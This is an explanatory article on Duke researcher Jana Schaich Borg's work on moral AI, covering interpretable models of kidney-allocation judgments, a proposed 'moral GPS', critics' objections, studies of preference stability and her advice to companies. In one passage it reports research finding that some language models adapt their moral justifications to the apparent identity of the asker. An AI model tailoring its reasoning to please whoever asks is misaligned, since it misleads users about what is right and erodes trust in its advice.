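# Jana Schaich Borg's talks, interviews and podcasts on moral AI

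## Who is Jana Schaich Borg, and what does she mean by moral AI?

Jana Schaich Borg is a neuroscientist and data scientist at Duke University, and an Associate Research Professor in its Social Science Research Institute. She studies how people make social and moral decisions, and since 2018 she has worked on AI systems that model those decisions. She wrote *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024, in paperback 2026) with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who holds a chair in practical ethics at Duke, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who was also at Duke when the project began. The book is for general readers and covers safety, privacy, fairness, responsibility and whether a machine can incorporate human morality. According to the publisher's summary, the three argue that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they think carefully about the values they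 want it to have.

She came to AI from research on psychopaths and rats. In an early interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded some of the team's first work, she recalled that when she entered the field, nearly everyone thought moral judgment was a deliberate, cognitive process. Around 2005 she began working with clinical psychopaths. Since they lack empathy, she expected their moral judgment to be impaired too, but in almost every situation they could tell her the right thing to do. "But they never did it," she said. She turned from what people say is right to what moves them to act, and found that empathy tracked moral behaviour better than stated principles did. In her animal work she found that a rat will give up something it cares about to spare another rat a shock, and that this involves the same deep, evolutionarily old brain regions that matter in humans.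 She told the interviewer that her aim throughout was to prevent violence and help people treat each other better, so she cares about behaviour more than judgment. That preference is slightly at odds with a project to predict judgments, and it explains why she puts so much weight on how people receive a machine's advice.

### The public record

The journalist Richard Sergay interviewed all three future co-authors for a series named *Stories of Impact*. The transcript is undated, but he most likely spoke to her in 2018 or 2019, some five years before the book. Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant record, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, lists her as director of a $205,147 project that ran from July 2018 to August 2020, and Stories of Impact's *Enhancing Human Morality through Artificial Intelligence* (2019) appears to be the video made from the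 interview. The foundation reissued the material as a Stories of Impact (2020) podcast episode and on a web page, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* (2021).

Most of the other items date from 2024. On 19 March Stories of Impact (2024) released a second episode with the team, about kidney allocation. On 26 March Schaich Borg spoke in Washington at a workshop on AI and neuroscience held by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. Cohen Veterans Bioscience's *National Academies Workshop* gives the workshop's dates, and her slides are public as *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*. On 15 May she was the guest on *Into the Magic Shop*, the physician Jim Doty's podcast. Later that year she wrote an essay for CogX, a British technology festival. The German careers platform herCAREER has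 published an undated interview with her and a recorded talk, *Moral AI*. She appeared on the Behavioral Design Podcast on 1 May 2025.

Her own words are in the Sergay transcript, the slides, the CogX essay and the herCAREER interview. Other people wrote the show notes for *Stories of Impact* and *Into the Magic Shop*, so those are evidence of the topics discussed more than of her views.

### Two meanings of moral AI

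Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that the team liked the name "moral artificial intelligence" partly because it is ambiguous. It can mean AI that people make and use ethically, or AI that models human moral judgment and produces its own verdict on a case. Schaich Borg made the same distinction in herCAREER's *How AI is teaching us to overthink our morality*, where she described two questions behind her work: how to build morality into AI systems so that they act in line with our values, and how a society can use AI in line with those values.

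A system can be moral AI in one of these senses but not the other. A spam filter can treat everyone's mail fairly without a model of anyone's morality. A hospital could use an excellent model of its surgeons' moral judgment to avoid accountability to patients.

She uses the phrase both ways. Her CogX essay, *Moral AI and How Organisational Leaders Can Get There* (2024), is mostly advice to companies on making and using AI ethically. But in it she also calls herself a "Moral AI technology creator", and that technology includes AI that learns to decide in line with human values and tools that help people make more consistent moral decisions. The National Academies slides are almost entirely about modelling moral judgment, though on one she warns that technical tools are not enough to make people use AI ethically.

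Schaich Borg told Sergay that the team was building artificial intelligence "with a small i", meaning something that helps to solve a problem, with no claim that it matches a human being. The system's one fixed goal is to predict what a given person would call right or wrong. Asked whether morality has a universal definition, she said she didn't think so, and that this didn't bother her, because everyone has some sense of what is moral to them, which is what she asks about in her experiments. Sinnott-Armstrong, in his part of the interview, said he believes that a single morality applies to all humans, even if many people fail to see it. The two answers can both be true, since hers was about a definition and his was about morality itself. The method needs only each person's own sense of right and wrong.

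### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), by Sinnott-Armstrong and another philosopher, Joshua Skorburg, gives the fullest account of how the team would get that sense into a computer. Schaich Borg did not co-write it, but it describes in detail the approach that her slides show in pictures.

In a top-down approach, programmers choose moral principles and write them into the system, which applies them to cases. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the famous example, but they break down quickly. A robot that may not harm a human, or let one come to harm, cannot obey when it can stop an attacker only by injuring him. A principle of minimising suffering would be satisfied by killing everybody. Lists of duties, such as fidelity, justice and beneficence, avoid such results by letting one duty override another, but the computer then needs a way to determine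 when one should. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the worst difficulty is that somebody must first pick the principles, and moral theorists do not agree on them.

A bottom-up approach has the system learn morality from examples of human judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine about a thousand people, each describing a hundred moral problems in their own words and then judging a hundred written by others. A neural network trains on 90% of the scenarios, and the researchers check its predictions on the remaining 10%. Nobody has to choose a principle. One drawback is that the network needs a huge amount of data, since any word in a description might turn out to matter. Another is opacity, because the network may predict that people will condemn an act without giving any reason that they would recognise. The need for data is less of a problem now that language models train on a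 large share of all written text. Schaich Borg's slides cite Delphi, a 2021 research system trained on people's ethical judgments, whose answers human raters found acceptable 92% of the time. Opacity is a problem even when the answers are acceptable, because a patient who loses a kidney to somebody else would still want to know why.

In the team's hybrid approach, people say which features of a case matter, and machine learning then works out from their choices how heavily they weigh each one. Because the features come from people, the resulting model can be interpretable, meaning that a person can read and correct its reasons. On one of her slides, Schaich Borg told the workshop that the team is committed to interpretable methods over "black box models".

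### The method, step by step

Kidneys are the test case because the shortage forces a choice about who gets one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg put the number of people waiting for a kidney in the United States at roughly 100,000. Some kidneys come from people who have died. Others come through kidney exchanges, in which a willing donor who does not match a relative gives to a stranger, and the stranger's own donor gives to that relative in return. Computers already search for the best set of swaps. Conitzer pointed out to Sergay that any such program follows some policy about whom to favour, whether or not anyone has thought about it. Schaich Borg said one reason for starting with kidneys was that the setting is slow and orderly compared with, say, a self-driving car about to crash.

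The researchers begin by asking people which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The second question lets participants say in advance what they would count as bias. The researchers then merge duplicates, clear up vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed and ask new participants about the edited list. Nearly everyone in the team's early surveys agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not count, and that urgency, time on the waiting list, life expectancy and the chance of a successful transplant should. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient.

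Schaich Borg told Sergay that the same surveys were an empirical matter and "not a normative one." She said the exchanges used only medical and practical criteria, such as blood type and distance, and the people surveyed wanted others added. Almost everyone, she said, accepted age as one of them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, however, list age among the criteria most exchanges already consider. Exchanges differ in their rules, as she also said, so the gap between public opinion and practice may be narrower in some places than her account implies.

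People are better at naming a morally relevant feature than at saying how much it should weigh. So instead of asking for weights, the researchers next show each participant two patients, each favored by different features, and ask who should get the kidney. The participant can also choose to flip a coin, which shows the researchers which differences are too small for that person to care about. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million possible pairs, too many to ask about, so the team looks for the most informative pairs. Sinnott-Armstrong spoke of 30 to 50 choices per person. The 2021 article describes a hypothetical surgeon answering hundreds, and Schaich Borg acknowledged in the interview that it is hard to get enough data from a single individual.

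A learning algorithm then fits a model to that person's choices, and the researchers test the model on perhaps ten pairs it has not seen. If it gets eight right, they use the two misses to adjust it and test it again on new pairs. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that an early demonstration at a computer science conference had done better than chance, "but not as well as we would have hoped".

In the last step, the person whose judgments the system models reads the model and corrects it. The following example uses invented numbers and a standard formula for modelling choices between two options. Suppose one user's choices imply a weight of 0.05 for each year of life a transplant would add, 0.2 for each year on the waiting list and 0.3 for each dependant.

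| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.05 | 30 → 1.5 | 12 → 0.6 |
| Years waited | 0.2 | 1 → 0.2 | 5 → 1.0 |
| Dependants | 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **1.7** | **2.2** |

The model turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The chance that this user would choose A is 1/(1 + e^(B − A)), which here is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, so the advice is to give the kidney to B.

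The user then looks at the weights and sees that one dependant counts as much as six extra years of life, which may surprise her. Suppose she decides that dependants should not count at all, because a childless patient's life is worth no less, and removes the feature. B's score falls to 1.6, the chance of choosing A rises to about 52%, and the advice changes from B to A.

The decision only just reverses, and 52% is close to a coin flip. But she can read the weights and see what would change the decision, whereas a black box that printed only "B" would have given her nothing to correct. With everything else fixed, A and B tie when a dependant has a weight of 0.05, the same as one added year of life. So she only needs to decide whether a dependant should count for more than one added year of a patient's life, which she can think about without a complete theory of how family obligations bear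 on medicine.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that moral judgment is more complicated than adding up simple weights. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but count for nothing if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A model can include such interactions, but this means more questions for the user and a longer list of terms to read.

They also want to go beyond the user's own edits and correct a model for ignorance, confusion and bias. If people change their choices after learning more about transplants, the researchers can estimate what an uninformed participant would have chosen if informed. If a feature strongly affects choices when patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, confusion may be the cause. Hiding a patient's race helps against prejudice, though a postcode can still suggest it. A user who removes a weight herself can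 see what she has changed, whereas a statistical correction adds a judgment she never made to the model of her views. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg said in 2021 that they had not tested all of these ideas.

### The moral GPS

Schaich Borg hopes this work will lead to what she calls a moral GPS, an AI aid that tells a person what their own considered moral views imply in a given case. In her 2024 slides, she describes it as something the team is "in the process of developing". Users would design, correct and fine-tune a personal model through an interactive interface. When they later consulted it about a decision, it would flag choices that fit badly with the model they said they wanted to follow. She lists two benefits of letting people correct the model: it becomes more accurate, and they become clearer about what they believe and why (a cartoon user on the slide exclaims, "I didn't know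 I thought that!").

The idea depends on training the model when the user is calm and has time to think. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg tell of a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. with the news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose among his patients, no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them better than others. Schaich Borg's main reason for not leaving moral judgments entirely to humans was that people get tired and fall ill, and decide less well after a day of decisions than they did in the morning. A model trained on choices made at 3 a.m. would reflect the surgeon's tiredness as well as his values. If he trains it when he is rested, it can predict, in the words of her slides, "What your calm, rested, and thoughtful self would think is morally right." He still makes the decision, but he has some reason for confidence if the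 prediction matches his choice and a reason to stop and look again if it doesn't.

The idea that people judge better when they are calm is a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption. Schaich Borg told Sergay that she does not rank deliberate judgment above emotional judgment in general, and some of what a doctor feels at the bedside may be information that a survey leaves out. The comparison with satellite navigation is also limited here, because a driver who ignores the device soon learns whether it was right about the road, but nobody gets that kind of confirmation for a decision about a kidney.

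In the interview, she said the system could tell people how they compare with their profession, their community or the population at large, as well as whether they are consistent with their own past choices and stated principles. A person's choices can be consistent but prejudiced, and a comparison with others might reveal that. It also raises the problem that made her most nervous, which was how to combine many people's moral views in a way that everyone would accept as fair.

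The team has begun to look beyond kidneys. In her slides, she mentions other scarce medical resources, job applications and promotions. In a 2022 study, she, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and others surveyed the British public on which features of patients should matter when ventilators run short. The study is listed among the outputs of Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence*, a Duke student research project.

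None of this helps if people ignore the advice, just as the psychopaths she worked with for years knew the right answer but did not act on it. She told Sergay that half of the project was working out how to present the information so that people would accept it, and that the team did not yet know how. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the proceedings of the workshop, credits her and two other participants with the similar point that clear directions on a GPS screen matter as much as a good mapping algorithm. She said in the interview that strong emotion can shut out the thinking a person needs to take correction. She expected some people to find criticism easier to hear from a machine than from a colleague, and others to find it harsher, "yet another thing that's supposed to be right". Her working theory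 was that the system would have to learn how each person makes decisions and present its advice accordingly.

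## How does she answer people who doubt that AI can or should have morals?

Schaich Borg gave most of her replies to doubters in the early interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, before people commonly asked chatbots for moral advice. She was defending a modest system that predicts what a person would call right or wrong and leaves the decision to them, so some objections have little force against it. The most damaging evidence comes from experiments that she and her team ran later.

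### Whose morality?

When Sergay asked who defines the morality that goes into the machine, she answered, "it's you who define it." She thinks some moral ideas last, such as the idea that unjust harm is wrong, though what people count as unjust has changed. But her system doesn't need a settled definition of injustice, because it compares a user's decision with that user's own earlier choices and stated principles. She accepted that hospital boards in North Carolina and San Francisco might reach different conclusions.

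This is a good answer for a personal adviser, but it helps much less with a kidney exchange, where one policy applies to every patient, including those who reject the values behind it. She was most nervous about the problem of combining many people's views, which she told Sergay was as much theoretical as technical.

In her interview with herCAREER, Schaich Borg said there are more than 20 official definitions of fairness and that it will be very hard to agree on which to build into a system. This suggests that more data won't solve the problem. In response to a question about bias against women in recruiting and lending, she asked whether gender fairness would mean equal access or an advantage to compensate for past discrimination.

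In an invented example, an employer has 50 jobs and 200 applicants, half of them men and half women. Because women have had less access to training, 60 of the men are qualified but only 40 of the women. If every qualified applicant has the same chance, the employer hires 30 men and 20 women. If men and women get equal shares of the jobs, the employer hires 25 of each, and a qualified woman has a 62.5% chance of being hired, compared with 42% for a qualified man. No algorithm can satisfy both definitions as long as the groups differ in how many are qualified and the employer hires only qualified people.

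A survey can count how many people favour each rule, but people who favour a losing rule still have to live under the winning one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which Schaich Borg co-authored, reports an experiment that put the same kidney case to 52 people repeatedly, and the answers split 53% to 47%. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), another study of kidney choices, found that models of individuals predicted better than a model of the group. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Schaich Borg, suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group deliberates until it reaches a consensus. That might well give a policy more legitimacy, but the assembly, not the AI, would have to reach the agreement.

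### Why not leave moral decisions to humans?

Besides citing fatigue and illness, Schaich Borg told Sergay that most moral judgments are instinctive and that people often find principles for them afterwards. Instinct saves effort, as wearing the same clothes every day does, but it goes wrong when a case has details that deserve attention. Under her proposal, surgeons would still make the final decision, and she imagined one of them saying "that was nice, thanks for that recommendation" and doing something else.

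Conitzer instead told Sergay that a self-driving car has to act before it can consult anybody, and that a kidney exchange has more possible matches than a person can search. These are stronger arguments for automation than Schaich Borg's, but they apply only in such settings, and not, for example, to a surgeon who has only two patients to choose between.

Members of the public seem to want roughly the arrangement she describes. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful and 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously, with a lot of human oversight.

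But fatigue may explain less than she suggests. Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people contradicted themselves because they answered too quickly. In the hard cases, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. The experiment did not measure tiredness, so it doesn't refute her, but it suggests that people also waver because the case is close. Neither rest nor a model of the same person's choices will prevent that kind of wavering.

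### Would people lose moral skill?

Schaich Borg raised this objection herself. When Sergay asked whether a transplant board might ignore the computer, she described the opposite problem. People who relied on it all the time, she said, might lose their "moral strength" for lack of practice, and then follow it even when it made a mistake or contradicted their values.

The planned moral GPS is a partial remedy because users would build and correct the model themselves. But someone could do that work carefully at the start and then put in little effort for years. One of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of letting the computer do "the cold math" and following the result without regret or guilt. That is only one person, but it is the attitude Schaich Borg was worried about, and a tool that sounds fair and personal may encourage it.

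There is some evidence that advice of this kind influences people. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by members of the team in which participants' kidney choices varied with the nature and source of the feedback they received. Finding out whether this leaves people better or worse at judging alone would take a longer trial, perhaps one that takes the tool away from some users after several months.

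She told herCAREER that she also fears a "famine of social interaction" because people spend hours with chatbots instead of each other. She added that some autistic people and people with post-traumatic stress find an AI easier to talk to.

### Will biased data corrupt the system?

Schaich Borg expects that it often will. She told Sergay that the data behind an algorithm are often flawed in ways its makers did not anticipate, and that her project would monitor and test for such flaws. In the herCAREER interview she said that developers could counteract bias with different training or a corrected algorithm, but that "the real problem is that we don't."

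That is a fair complaint about some biases. Conitzer's example was a speech recogniser that works well for the majority dialect and badly for a minority one. Its makers can collect more recordings of the minority dialect and check the output against what the speakers said. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) is about a bias in language models that few people would defend, so it is also fairly clear what a fix should achieve there.

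Many moral judgments have nothing comparable to check against. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted a history of violent crime to count against a patient, while others feared that this would carry existing social biases into kidney allocation. They also disagreed about obesity, which some treated as a medical risk or a sign of irresponsibility and others traced to poverty or genes. A model that learns from someone's choices to penalise a criminal record may have picked up a prejudice or a sincere view about what people deserve, since either could produce the same choices. Schaich Borg acknowledges that to fix a bias, people have to define what they are trying to fix. So her claim that developers could correct bias holds only where they already agree on what fairness requires.

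### Can a machine understand morality?

This doubt made the news in late 2024, when reporters noticed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was funding some of the team's research. The company had awarded $1 million over three years to "Making Moral AI", a project led by Sinnott-Armstrong with Schaich Borg as co-investigator. Its aim, according to a Duke press release quoted by the technology site eWeek, was to "develop algorithms that can predict human moral judgments" in medicine, law and business, where morally relevant features conflict. According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch, another news site, that he was not allowed to talk about the work.

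The project was hardly secret, however. Schaich Borg had disclosed OpenAI's funding on her workshop slides that March, and Boerstler and colleagues acknowledged it in their August paper, whose results were not encouraging for the approach. heise online reports that the funding ends in 2025, while Duke University's record of the grant, *Making Moral AI*, lists it as running from 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026.

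The press raised broad objections. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) raised the question of who determines the moral framework, as well as concerns about military and surveillance uses. It also described current systems as good at recognising patterns but lacking the understanding that ethical reasoning needs. eWeek called it "a long shot" for the technology to grasp the nuances of moral judgment, especially where emotion matters. heise online pointed out that models learn from past human decisions, that developers cannot rule out misuse, and that philosophers have argued for centuries about what is moral.

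Schaich Borg had answered the point about understanding years earlier. She told Sergay that the system contains what humans think morality is, "not what the machine thinks is morality." She said it might reach its predictions differently from a person, but its goal would never change and it could not become conscious. This is a sound reply for the kidney model, just as a pollster's model can forecast someone's vote without having political opinions. But the reply doesn't address misuse, and a system that only predicts human judgments cannot show that those judgments are wrong.

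Critics had made a similar complaint about Delphi, which Schaich Borg's slides cite. Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi answered open and yes-or-no moral questions and judged which of two statements was morally better. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique published the following month, objected that Delphi could only approximate the judgments of the population it learned from, but presented them as prescriptions. Some of its training examples were not about morality. The critique also argued that people form their ethics through debate and dissent, so nobody can extract them from public opinion at a single moment. The 92% acceptance rate on Schaich Borg's slide measures agreement with raters, so a system could score just as well by approving of an unjust custom in a society that accepts it. She did not present the figure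 as proof that the problem was solved, and she wrote on a later slide that AI and human moral judgment both "need some help".

Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that people can find language models' moral advice as good as professional ethicists' or better. But the research also found that some models' concrete judgments don't match their abstract principles, and that some models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) suggests that models can also reach human-like verdicts without reading people's motives as humans do.

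Researchers are still trying to find out whether such models have any components specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 of them and explains why this is hard to establish. A component that changes a model's verdict on a theft might respond to moral content, to norms of every kind (including etiquette), or just to a cue word in the prompt.

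Schaich Borg's reply doesn't apply to these general-purpose models, since nobody built them solely to predict one user's considered judgment. She wants a moral GPS to warn users when they stray from their own values, and a model that adjusts its reasons to whoever is asking could even do the opposite.

### Can a simple model capture moral judgment?

The kidney model avoids some of these faults because it is small and readable, with a handful of features and a weight for each. But people's moral judgment may not be that simple or stable. Schaich Borg anticipated part of this problem when she told Sergay that a perfect moral AI might be a "forever long project", because people's morality may change and the system would have to adapt. She and her colleagues have since measured how much people's answers change within two weeks.

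Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments in which online participants chose between two kidney patients, 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in one experiment and 52 in the other. They made their usual choice about 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but departed from it roughly 10–18% of the time on controversial ones. In the pair that split the answers 53 to 47, one patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants made their usual choice on this pair 86% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer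 to any repeated pair.

This limits what a moral GPS can do. Even a model that perfectly predicted someone's usual choice between two patients would disagree with about one in seven of their actual answers, and the tool might flag each disagreement as a departure from their values. Some would be slips the user wants to hear about. In other cases, the user may find the patients equally deserving and pick either, which is consistent even though the answers vary. Answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores, but those close calls are also the most informative about how a person weighs the features.

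The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison slightly understates how consistent people are, because each model in the same-person comparison drew on only one session, while each model in the different-person comparison drew on all of that person's sessions. Even for an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, one-session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The nine-point gap between 79.6% and 88.6% is probably a better guide to how much people's judgments shift between sessions.

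In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people, eight features and up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and they may be steadier than those who left. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers then trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and session-by-session models were both unstable than for the 147 people whose answers and models were both stable. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

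It isn't obvious what a system should do when people change how they decide. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would be a reason to trust the later ones. Schaich Borg advises people to train the model when they are calm, which would help with tiredness but wouldn't show which of two calm answers to follow. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show why a person changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too.

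In the 20 interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked people which features should count and had them talk through three pairs of patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a plain sum of weights cannot express. One participant thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and so cared only whether a patient had dependants. A weighted sum gives two dependants twice as many points as one, so no choice of weight fits that view. Others counted children only if they were young, or began to care about waiting time at around five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Six people lacked confidence in their judgments. Most liked giving each feature a weight but couldn't supply exact numbers. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but it does show that a person can fully understand an interpretable model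 and still not recognise their own reasoning in it.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build a readable model that comes closer. It first turns each feature into a score, using a rule that it learns from the person's choices. The rule might be a straight line, a threshold or a curve that levels off, and it can depend on another feature. The model then adds up the scores and converts the difference between the patients into a probability:

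P(choose A) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the person's rule for feature i, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same conversion as in the simpler kidney model. If every rule is a straight line, the formula reduces to that model.

The new model predicted 90% of choices in each of Boerstler's two experiments, and an ordinary weighted model predicted 90% and 89%. So simple models predict well, at least on pairs that are mostly random and often easy. The two models differ in what they would show a user. For one participant, the new model showed that any number of dependants counted about the same, and that extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependants. The weighted model showed neither rule, but it still predicted 76% of this person's choices, against 78% for the new model.

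When two models predict almost equally well, accuracy is a poor guide to which one describes how the person thinks. The best evidence for the richer model comes from simulated decision-makers, because the researchers had written their rules and could check the model against them. The richer model scored 89%, compared with 85% for the weighted model, and recovered thresholds that the weighted model could not show. Nobody has a real user's rules to check against, so the user has to read the model and say whether it is right. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views.

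## What does she tell companies that build or use AI to do?

In the last chapter of *Moral AI*, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer make five calls to action. Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a review for a Polish journal of theology and morality, lists them. Translated from his Polish, they are:

1. Scale up the tools for developing moral AI.
2. Share knowledge about good ways to put moral AI into practice.
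3. Provide training in AI ethics.
4. Start a discussion with users.
5. Introduce public rules on moral AI.

"Moral AI" here means AI that people make and use ethically. The first four items are mainly for companies and the fifth for governments, although universities can also build tools and train people.

According to Szczęch, the chapter starts from a gap between the principles people write for AI and the AI that companies build. The principles are not law, so nobody has to follow them, and developers lack training in decisions with moral consequences. The available tools don't address tight deadlines, financial pressure or poor communication between the people who make a system and the people who use it. After releasing a product, its makers tend to extend it instead of fixing its ethical problems. There is also no generally accepted way to measure a product's moral effects.

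Schaich Borg had been making this argument on her own for some years. In *Four investment areas for ethical AI* (2021), she called the problem a "publication-to-practice gap". In *The AI Field Needs Translational Ethical AI Research* (2022), she described a wave of ethical principles followed by a wave of technical tools, and said neither had much effect on the daily work of people who make and use AI. Medicine and ecology had found similar gaps and invested heavily in subfields that study how results get from the laboratory into use. She thinks AI researchers have a moral duty to do the same.

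Szczęch says this chapter delivers the practical suggestions promised in the preface, but he finds no concrete guidance on developing AI elsewhere in the book. His main complaint is that the book is superficial. He also can't tell whom it is for, since it explains the basics to beginners but directs its calls to action at AI developers, who don't need the basics. That is a fair point about engineers, but an executive without a technical background might well need both. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, strongly recommends the book and calls the last chapter "a very useful contribution", mentioning its advice on the "fail fast and fail often" culture of start-ups. *A Faustian fable* (Ball, 2024) reviews the book alongside three others for the *Times Literary Supplement*, and a five-page *Book review* (2026) appears in the May issue of the *Journal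 of Human Values*.

### Why she puts leaders in charge

Schaich Borg's CogX essay is more clearly addressed to leaders of organisations, and it begins with how distrust harms them. She cites one poll in which 35% of Americans trusted AI businesses to do what is right, and another in which 15% trusted companies to develop AI responsibly. She adds that the words "artificial intelligence" in a product description can put buyers off.

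She also writes that 36% of organisations interviewed in 2022 had already faced legal challenges or lost revenue, customers or employees because of AI bias. The figure comes from DataRobot (2022), which sells "trusted AI" software and so has an interest in such numbers. In 2021 it surveyed more than 350 technology managers, data scientists and development leads in the United States and Britain whose organisations used AI or planned to, so the sample is a poor guide to organisations in general. The 36% reported "challenges or direct business impact" from biased algorithms. Of these, 62% had lost revenue and 35% had paid legal fees, or about 22% and 13% of the whole sample. DataRobot also found that 77% of organisations had a test for bias before they discovered any. Some may have found the bias because of the test, but the finding still fits her view that tools alone don't solve the problem.

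Her main example is Google's Gemini chatbot, whose image generator Google paused in February 2024 after it showed people from history with the wrong racial identities. Critics called this unfairly "woke". She presumes that Google had over-corrected for some other bias in the model. Google had an elite legal compliance team and had created many of the technical tools for making AI fairer, but neither prevented the scandal.

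The affair, she writes, cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than $70 billion. That was a fall in market value, not spending or lost revenue. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* gave the figure on 26 February 2024, when the shares fell by as much as 4.4% in a day. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the loss at $96.9 billion, counting from the previous Thursday, when Google paused the feature. Investors were worried about more than moral trust. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg News feared that people would come to see Google's AI as unreliable and that competitors would take some of its search business.

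Schaich Borg thinks companies lack leadership on ethics. Employees have had to make hard ethical choices largely on their own, such as which of the competing kinds of fairness to aim for. She wants leaders to make those choices and take responsibility for them, to document which values should guide a team when priorities conflict, and to admit it when a company's incentives get in the way of ethical work. For an image generator, somebody senior would have to decide how to weigh variety in the pictures against historical accuracy. It is hard to say whether that would have prevented Google's problems, since she doesn't discuss who at the company decided what.

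### The steps, in order

Schaich Borg advises leaders to begin with an anonymous survey that asks employees what helps and what hinders them when they try to put ethical goals into practice. Leaders should then set up a channel through which people at any level can raise an ethical concern about an AI product. Managers have to encourage people to use it and report back on how they dealt with each concern. A brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, drew on earlier interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners and described significant risks for workers who advocate for ethical AI. Schaich Borg mentions anonymity only for the survey, but the channel probably needs it too.

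Technical teams should start ethics reviews as soon as anyone considers an AI project, and repeat them often. The reviews have to suit agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles. Teams can still change what a product is for at the idea stage, but a week before launch they may be able to do little except delay it.

Companies have made some progress in this direction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The older studies mostly describe individual advocates who improvised tests for bias, often after a public incident. The newer ones describe regular procedures, and some teams now look for bias while they are still defining the problem. However, companies usually involve users only after finishing the core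 features, which falls short of the discussion with users that the book calls for. Most of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, so it is largely unknown how much the procedures improve the products.

Schaich Borg then recommends training in "moral systems thinking", the skill of handling ethical problems inside real organisations, where people disagree and face competing pressures. An engineer may know what a fairness metric measures and still not know what to do when the sales team has promised a launch date. She thinks people learn this skill through practice, feedback and failure, so isolated online modules will rarely be enough, and companies have to create situations in which people can make mistakes without harming customers. She would put a chief learning officer in charge of the training, even if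 the company has to send that person back to graduate school first. She also suggests paying for technical staff to study ethics and for compliance staff to learn some engineering.

The need for training is well documented. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people whose job included this work often lacked the expertise for it. A 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, which the review covers, found that employees learned on the job from mentors and peers, which fits her preference for practice over modules. There is less evidence that training changes what people do. *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, a position paper on workshops in which developers assess their own systems, notes that researchers have not yet evaluated how approaches for cultivating practical wisdom work in practice.

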